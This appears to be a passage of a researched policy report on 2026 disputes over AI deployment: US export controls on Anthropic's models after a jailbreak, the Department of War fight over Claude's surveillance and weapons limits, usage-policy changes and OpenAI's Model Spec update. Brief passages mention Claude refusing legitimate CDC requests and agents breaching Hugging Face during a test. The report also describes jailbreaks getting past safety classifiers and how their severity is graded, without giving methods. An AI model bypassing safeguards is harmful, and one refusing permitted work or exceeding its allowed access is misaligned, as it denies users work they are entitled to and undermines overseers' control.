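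Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin built into its filters. These filters, called classifiers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets through only this margin, a more serious one unlocks a specific harmful ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

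The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that Amazon's particular findings were not dangerous, but it cannot settle whether Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed in other ways. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so an official could reasonably worry that one bypass meant others existed.

The other evidence is mixed. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that the head of the British institute's red team had announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak four days before the directive. If the date in this second-hand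 account is right, the announcement came the day before launch.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, based on a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. Because Lutnick gave no reasons, outsiders cannot tell which of these concerns persuaded him, or whether Anthropic was responding to the one that did.

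### The terms of return

Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June he withdrew the June controls on both models.

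The main change to Fable 5 was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in cooperation with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, including some routine coding and debugging, so the product customers got back was somewhat less useful than the original.

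Anthropic published its other undertakings alongside this change. They differ in which models they cover and in how much they require.

| Undertaking | Models it covers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for testing | Deployed and later models | What counts as significant, and the deadline for reporting |
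| Give government testers early access to models and their safeguards | Later models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security | How long testing lasts, and what happens if the testers object |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint security research | No particular model | How much |
| Work towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security | Models from any developer that takes part | What the standard requires |

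The legal link between Anthropic's security commitments and the lifting of export controls is weaker than The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* suggests when it describes the commitments as given in exchange. In the statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on the basis of the risks the models "now presented", and did not make their availability depend on Anthropic keeping its promises about later models. Anthropic's own post set no penalty for breaking the commitments and described them as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. The company still has a strong reason to comply, because it has seen how quickly the government can impose controls by letter.

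Anthropic promised to let officials test a model before broad release, but did not promise to wait for their approval. Officials seemed to expect more. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. Conditions on future releases were also spreading to companies that had received no directive. Mondaq reports that on 26 June another developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

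### Acting on new evidence

There is a good case for letting a government intervene after launch, because testing cannot find every bypass in advance and a government that could act only before release could not respond to whatever people discovered later. Officials also say they tried a milder step first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there would have been no directive if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

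Export law let the government act quickly, but the directive was a poor match for the problem. It restricted users by nationality, although officials were worried about a bypass. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied while leaving the bypass open to every American and shutting out security teams in allied countries. The directive stopped the bypass only because the company had no such check.

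Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company objected that it had received no written evidence and no standard to meet. It added that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

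An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level. This makes sense if the worry was what the underlying model could do, but the government had known about that before 9 June. A source close to Anthropic said that officials were told of the release several times and did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company went further and claimed explicit approval. A developer has a much stronger claim to rely on an approval than on silence, though neither prevents a government from responding to something new.

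The government had also just announced a different approach. Ten days before the directive, the White House had chosen voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick to explain the change. In the letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked:

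- whether the department had followed the notice process required by statute
- whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard
- when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem
- who could restore access, and on what criteria.

An amendment procedure settles much the same things in advance for a company's own policy, but the government had no published equivalent for withdrawing a model.

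### Customers who had built on the model

Customers were not involved in the dispute and received no warning. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a business could lose service even if all its staff were American. Firms whose software automatically adopted the newest model were especially exposed. Older Claude models stayed online, so many customers could switch back. But security teams using Mythos 5 lost a tool that Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities.

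Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for drafting court documents, sued the government on 23 June. The company employs Canadians who work from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. It said the harm was immediate and existential because a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving field may never catch up.

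Legion did rely on Fable 5, but it had been able to use the model for only three days and had presumably run its service on other models until then, so recovering should have been easier than after a year of building on it. Its stronger point is that it had done nothing wrong and could contest the decision only in court. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the directive was lawful.

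Anthropic apologised to customers and reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which cited Forbes for the refund offer, warned business customers that standard service agreements typically do not cover suspensions ordered by a government.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let most paying subscribers use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July. This was fewer days than it had originally promised, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. After complaints, Anthropic extended the offer to 12 July, and it eventually ended on 19 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that subscribers on the more expensive plans then kept limited access, while those on the Pro and standard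 Team plans received a one-time credit of $100 and had to pay for further use. None of the offers covered the cost of interrupted work. Anthropic linked the later limits to heavy demand, so they were a commercial decision, not a government condition.

### What could have been settled before launch

Nobody could have written a filter for Amazon's technique before Amazon found it. Anthropic also had to build the new classifier before it could measure how many harmless requests the classifier would block. These discoveries justified some change to Fable 5 after release.

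Most of the rest was foreseeable. Anthropic had predicted that people would find jailbreaks, and the government had helped test the safeguards. Before 9 June, the two could have agreed how to judge the severity of a bypass, who would judge it and how long the company would have to fix it. They could also have chosen an interim measure. Anthropic eventually sent suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 while everything else continued to work, and a cruder version of this might have been possible on 12 June. It would have interrupted a good deal of legitimate security work, but far less than the total shutdown did.

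Anthropic could also have prepared to check nationality, though it had less reason to expect that demand. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic later began to fill one of these gaps. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability. But Anthropic proposed the scale after calling that bypass minor, so it has an interest in which findings count as severe. Amazon's involvement provides some balance, and the government can still reach its own view.

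The proposal is also vague about how to respond to a given score. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banks. The proposal gives no deadline for a less serious case like the one in June, where the parties disagreed about the severity.

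The Commerce Department has since shown that it can act quickly and still publish its rules. In November its Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication and gave the public 60 days to comment. The rule covers advanced chips and the remote use of computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it also removes a control on the weights of the most advanced models, a control that the previous administration introduced and the department never enforced.

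## Military contracts: disputes over use limits after signing

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to impose a new condition on Anthropic's models. A few months earlier, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had tried as a customer to remove two limits that had applied to its use of Claude from the start. It needed Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic refused. The government then tried to shut the company out of all federal work, which led to two court cases with opposite results. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and announced stronger surveillance terms within days.

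### The limits on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the partners accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

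The department did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so they worked only if the department and its contractors kept to them. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or switch it off once the model was running on the department's systems. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

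### The demand and the deadline

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic dates this demand to September. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

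Anthropic objected to this wording most strongly over surveillance. Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of almost anyone's life. An agency could therefore carry out mass surveillance while keeping a promise to act lawfully. Amodei thought autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to run them.

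Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. He called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would prevent it from working with other agencies and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a supplier on security grounds. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

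Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and it estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

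The contract talks continued even after Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, sent Amodei revised wording and told him, "I think we are very close here".

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) announced that the company had reached a deal the day before to supply models for classified work. OpenAI did not say when the parties signed it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) treated the deal as a revision of a contract from June 2025, but OpenAI described it as a new agreement and said it had previously held back from classified work.

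The clauses that OpenAI published allow the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, whereas Anthropic's ban did not depend on such a requirement.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal and some users cancelled their ChatGPT accounts. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. OpenAI published two additional clauses on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it, and neither side appears to have announced a signing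 since.

| | Clauses published on 28 February | Clauses added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| What the department may not do | Use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Intentionally use it for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Included in the ban on deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring |
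| Relation to existing law | The ban applies "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and directives it lists | The ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names three of them |

The most important addition concerns purchased data, the example Amodei had used two days before OpenAI published its agreement. The original clause did not rule out monitoring that was lawful and subject to some constraint. The department has now agreed not to use OpenAI's models to deliberately track or monitor Americans, even with data it bought legally.

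The new wording may still not cover information about Americans that an agency collects incidentally while investigating foreigners, because the department would not be surveilling those Americans deliberately. The phrase "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean either that the department must obey both the ban and those laws, or that the ban covers only what the laws already forbid. The second reading would make the reference to purchased data largely pointless, since buying such data is often legal, but a court might have to decide which reading applies.

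The added clauses do not require OpenAI to look for violations or to stop the service if it finds one. OpenAI says that, as with any contract, it could terminate the agreement if the department broke the terms.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described this exclusion as part of the additions. But the two published clauses do not mention those agencies, so it is unclear whether the exclusion is a contract term or only an assurance.

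OpenAI also claimed that the agreement ties the department to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", even if the government later relaxes them. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date (January 2023), but elsewhere refers to applicable law and department policy without specifying a version. If the department dropped its own requirement for human control, it could argue that the contract now allowed more uses.

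OpenAI presented its contract with the government as protecting three red lines. But Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that the contract simply permitted "all lawful use", according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database.

### Contract terms, usage policies and refusals

The two companies also relied on different means to enforce their limits. A limit may be a term of the contract, part of a usage policy that the contract refers to, or a restriction that only the model and its filters enforce.

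| Where the limit is | What happens if the customer crosses it | What the supplier can change alone |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the contract | The customer is in breach, and the supplier can seek the usual remedies if it finds out | It can generally waive the limit, but it cannot add a new one |
| A usage policy that the contract refers to | The same, provided that the policy binds that customer | It can add limits if the contract accepts future versions of the policy, but not if it fixes one version |
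| The model's refusals and the filters around it | The system does not carry out the task, even if the contract allows it | Almost anything, on a service that it runs itself. On a copy installed in the customer's systems, nothing until the customer accepts a replacement |

Anthropic's two limits were in a usage policy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "a purely contractual limit". The court's account does not establish whether the department's partners had agreed to accept new versions of the policy, and in this dispute Anthropic was removing restrictions rather than adding them. Anthropic could have waived the remaining limits on its own, but the department, which they restrained, could not remove them without Anthropic's agreement.

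A model's refusals can cause problems even when nobody disputes the terms. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow the agency's work. The refusals came from a safeguard designed for the general public that was blocking legitimate users, so the parties did not have to renegotiate a ban.

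Changing what Claude Gov refuses to do is slower, because Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. The department therefore had considerable control over any change in how Claude behaved on its systems.

OpenAI chose to enforce its limits mainly through the system itself. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, and can update its classifiers to check that the department respects the red lines. It also planned to involve security-cleared staff. OpenAI argued that this was more enforceable than Anthropic's arrangement, and it was right in one respect, because a supplier that cannot see how a customer uses a model will probably never learn of a breach. Running the models in the cloud also makes some weapons uses difficult, since a fully autonomous weapon would, according to OpenAI,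 need a model running on the device.

But these arrangements give OpenAI more practical power over military use than Anthropic had. OpenAI could tighten a filter overnight and block a lawful task without amending the contract. The department might object that it bought the right to all lawful uses, and OpenAI might reply that the contract makes this right subject to safety protocols. OpenAI could also loosen a filter without telling the public. The written ban would still apply but would be harder to enforce.

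### The department's case against a supplier's limits

The department's best argument is that once the armed forces depend on a system, people could die if a commander needs it for something unusual in an emergency and the terms of service are in dispute. The armed forces use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. No military would want to plan around calling a company for permission, but Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

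Company executives also lack a public mandate to set limits on military action. Congress, the courts and elected leaders set those limits, and the public can hold them to account to some degree. The exact scope of a term like "mass surveillance" is also uncertain, so a supplier that bans it will sometimes claim a say in what it means. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He objected to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

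AI's unpredictability makes such uncertainty worse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The government worried that Anthropic might secretly train its moral and policy judgments into a future model. Testing might miss a refusal that appeared only in rare circumstances.

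This argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, or to insist on different terms before relying on one. It is a weaker reason to demand that an existing supplier drop two limits that the department had already worked under and knew about when it came to depend on the product. The black-box problem also applies to every AI company, as the government conceded in court. If the department mainly feared interference by a supplier, OpenAI was an odd choice, because it could change its safeguards while the system was in use. The department could reply that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had accepted "all lawful purposes" in writing.

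### Anthropic's case for keeping the bargain

Anthropic could argue that it was asking for nothing new. The department had accepted Claude with the two limits, praised its performance and cleared the company for classified work. Anthropic had gone through the vetting and built special models on those terms. If a customer can demand different terms after the supplier has invested, the supplier has little reason to trust the agreement. Amodei also wrote that, as far as the company knew, the limits had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models.

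Anthropic rejected the claim that it wanted a veto over operations, saying in a March statement that its use limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A ban agreed in advance is different from approving missions one by one. The real-time calls Michael described would have arisen only because Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions to its limits. A strict ban with no exceptions would have kept the company out of individual decisions, but it would also have been less useful to the department in an emergency.

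The department's request arose from a new deployment, which weakens this case. The department was entitled to ask for different terms on GenAI.mil from those it had accepted for its existing use of Claude. It also had no duty to renew an agreement it no longer liked. The original agreement gave Anthropic a strong claim that the department should not rewrite existing terms by force, but no claim to future business. Anthropic largely accepted this. Amodei called the choice of contractor the department's "prerogative" and offered to keep Claude available on the proposed terms for as long as a transition required.

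The department used a security power that also affected Anthropic's dealings with other customers. If it had only let its agreements end, there would have been little to litigate.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, that it did not receive one of the formal determinations, dated 3 March, until 19 March. It had already sued by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department had also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun to remove Claude.

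In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that this covered hidden attacks, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

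The designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no means of doing so, and the government stopped defending the claim. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures just by accepting the terms on 27 February, because the government said in its filings that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed.

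The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had bad intentions. It concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to a model after delivery.

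The D.C. Circuit majority and Lin also interpreted some of the same events differently. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. In Lin's account, the refusals came from the commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve them. She found that an unnamed executive had questioned an operation, but that the company did nothing to stop it and Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection. The majority also thought the designation was a response to Anthropic refusing a contract term and was unrelated to its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law required malicious intent too.

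Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's permanent injunction still covers the designation she reviewed and related actions by federal agencies, but the department can exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts. Contractors must remove those products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

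If the September ruling stands, a supplier can still refuse to amend a defence contract, but the department may treat the refusal as grounds to exclude the supplier from other contractors' defence work too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its stated needs. Moving those restrictions from the contract into the model might not protect a supplier, because the majority also counted Claude's training and refusals as part of the risk.

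## User terms, model behaviour rules and downloaded weights

Unlike the Department of War, which could negotiate its terms with an AI developer, most people who use a model accept standard terms that the developer wrote and can rewrite. In October 2026, Anthropic revised its usage policy for everyone who uses Claude. Three weeks later, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but publishing the new version did not change the models already in use. Developers that release open weights have the least control over later use, because copies of the model run on other people's computers.

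### The usage policy of November 2026

Anthropic published the new usage policy on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November. That gave users 35 days' notice, compared with 31 days for the previous version, which the company announced in its *Usage Policy Update* in August 2025. Amendments to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, can take effect on the day the company publishes them.

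The revision tightened some rules and loosened others. Rijo (2026) compared it with the 2025 text in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and found several changes that affect ordinary customers.

| Subject | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic may act against a user | If it learns of a violation | If it suspects a violation |
| What it may do | Throttle, suspend or terminate access | The same, or warn the user or limit access |
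| Personalised political targeting | Banned outright | Allowed, unless it involves deception or misuse of personal data |
| Automatically generated content for publication | A high-risk use, requiring human review and disclosure of AI | No longer on the high-risk list |

Anthropic dropped the ban on political targeting because the ban could block harmless work, such as translating voter guides or telling voters how to fix a problem with their ballot, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026).

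The change from "learn" to "suspect" may affect more people than any of the new bans. Automated monitoring usually produces a probability that someone has broken a rule, and a company that waits for proof may act too late to prevent harm. But a business that depends on Claude can now lose access because of a mistaken suspicion. The milder responses reduce this risk if Anthropic uses them first, but the policy does not require it to do so.

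Anthropic replaced seven broad categories of high-risk use with 11 named areas, including credit, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual. For example, an insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full, but needs a human reviewer if Claude recommends paying only part of it.

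Anthropic also added controls for equipment that could injure someone and that Claude operates without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and the equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. A customer that had already built a robot around Claude might need to redesign it within the 35 days.

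### Clarifications and new rules

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. The clearest example is a new section on deceptive campaigns, which brings together rules previously scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Those rules already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The new section also specifically bans planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers.

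In several other changes, Anthropic wrote down what it already did or recommended. It already required human review of high-risk uses. Infobae reports that the controls on physical equipment build on a hardware standard the company had published earlier, and the ban on cruelty towards models followed its decision to let some of them end abusive conversations.

A clarification can still have practical consequences. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, pointed out that a customer or a company's own lawyers can now cite an explicit rule against a product team. Before the revision, that team might have argued that a general ban on deception did not cover its product. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic now also expressly bars unauthorised resale of Claude and the use of stolen or fraudulent payment methods.

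The cruelty rule is the hardest to apply. Anthropic limits it to extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction, testing and research. But CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company did not immediately answer when asked what counts as abusive or cruel. CBS also cites an essay from the previous month by Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, who argued that Anthropic was training Claude to think it might be conscious and that this would make AI harder to control.

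Hindustan Times reports that ending the conversation will remain the main means of enforcement. This is a light penalty, since the user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic could still suspend an account under its general powers, so a clearer definition of the prohibited conduct would help anyone whose work comes close to it.

### What a user who objects can do

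Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the usage policy and allow the company to revise the terms at its discretion. Continuing to use Claude after Anthropic posts new terms counts as agreeing to them, and anyone who does not accept them must stop using it. Someone who cancels keeps access until the end of the paid period but generally gets no refund.

The cost of leaving therefore depends on how long a subscription has left. Any 35-day period includes at least one monthly renewal date, so a monthly subscriber who acted promptly could leave before the new policy applied without paying for another month. Someone who had paid for a year on 1 October would have had more than ten months left on 12 November.

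Anthropic promises subscribers that it will not change the fee during a period they have already paid for, and that it will give at least 30 days' notice of an increase. It makes no such promise about the rules of use or the features of the service, so these could change during a paid period.

Two reasonable arguments support this difference. If criminals find a new way to misuse a model, the company cannot wait for every annual subscription to end before banning that misuse, and keeping a separate set of rules for each customer would be impractical. These arguments are weaker for changes with no urgent safety purpose, and they do not justify denying a refund to a customer who paid in advance and then lost a lawful use. Anthropic could offer refunds in such cases and still apply the new rule to everyone at once.

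### The law on changing consumer terms

Even if a company's terms allow it to change them, a change may not bind the customer. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted a revised contract on its website without telling an existing customer. The revision added charges and required him to take disputes to arbitration. Although he had continued to use the service for four years, a US federal appeals court held that he could not have agreed to terms he did not know about, and that customers had no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

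Anthropic announced its 2026 revision publicly and well in advance, so it is in a stronger position than that telephone company. If a customer disputed the change, a court might still ask whether that customer had received adequate notice. The clause in the terms that treats continued use as agreement might not be enough on its own.

In a February 2024 post, *AI (and other) Companies*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, addressed companies that had promised to protect customers' data and later wanted to use it to train AI. It warned that it could be unfair or deceptive to adopt looser data practices and tell people only through a quiet, retroactive change to the terms of service or privacy policy.

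The warning drew on earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company then changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. In 2023 the commission brought a similar charge against the genetic testing company 1Health, which had changed its policy to allow itself to share existing customers' data with a wider range of businesses. Both companies settled. In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply, but these were mainly about deceptive claims and business schemes, including a service advertised as a "robot lawyer", rather than changes to terms.

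These precedents give users little basis for challenging the 2026 usage policy, because Anthropic announced it openly and it governs use after 12 November. Users would have a stronger case if the company punished someone for an earlier use that the old policy had allowed. A rule that applies only to the future can still destroy the value of past work, as when a business must abandon a tool it has already built. The FTC's warning about data does not directly address such losses.

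European consumers have more specific protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term may be unfair if it lets a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 also covers changes to digital services supplied over time. A business may go beyond what is needed to keep the service working as agreed only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, and the business informs the consumer clearly and charges nothing extra.

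If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the consumer can generally end the contract free of charge within 30 days and recover the fees for the unused period. The business can avoid this by letting the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. A separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the contracting party Anthropic Ireland, whose European customers can rely on these rights whatever the terms provide. The rights may be hard to apply to a change in usage policy, because a company could argue that it changed only what customers may do with the service, not the service itself.

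### A new Model Spec for models trained on an older one

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA, the company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the update, and it was exploring new training methods to help them do so.

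thezvi compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. OpenAI left the red lines unchanged, along with the basic order of authority among instructions. At the top are root-level rules, which neither a user nor a business building on the model can override. A user can explicitly override a user-level rule, while a guideline is a weaker default that can give way to context.

The most relevant changes concern side effects, meaning unrequested consequences of a task. OpenAI moved its general rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, which may make little practical difference given what users could already authorise. It also told models to treat side effects as real, even if a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. This matters because a model that assumes its surroundings are artificial may do things it would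 otherwise avoid, and the agents that breached Hugging Face in July were taking a test.

But existing models do not pick up a new rule automatically, because a model does not normally consult the full Model Spec each time it answers. OpenAI has to train models to follow the rules, and one of its methods is called deliberative alignment. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of reasoning from the relevant rules. The model then answers more questions, and a second model, which is given the rules, scores the answers. Training adjusts the first model's weights to favour high-scoring answers, so that it can later apply the rules without being given them.

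After rewriting a rule, OpenAI has to prepare new examples, change the scoring and retrain the model. Until retraining is finished, it can put the new rule in the model's standing instructions, but the rule may conflict with behaviour the model learned in training.

OpenAI may also have good reasons not to retrain an older model when it edits the Model Spec. Businesses that use its API can choose a dated version of a model so that their software keeps working as tested. If OpenAI retrained that version, their products could start behaving differently without warning. As a result, OpenAI may be serving several models at once that it trained under different versions of the Model Spec.

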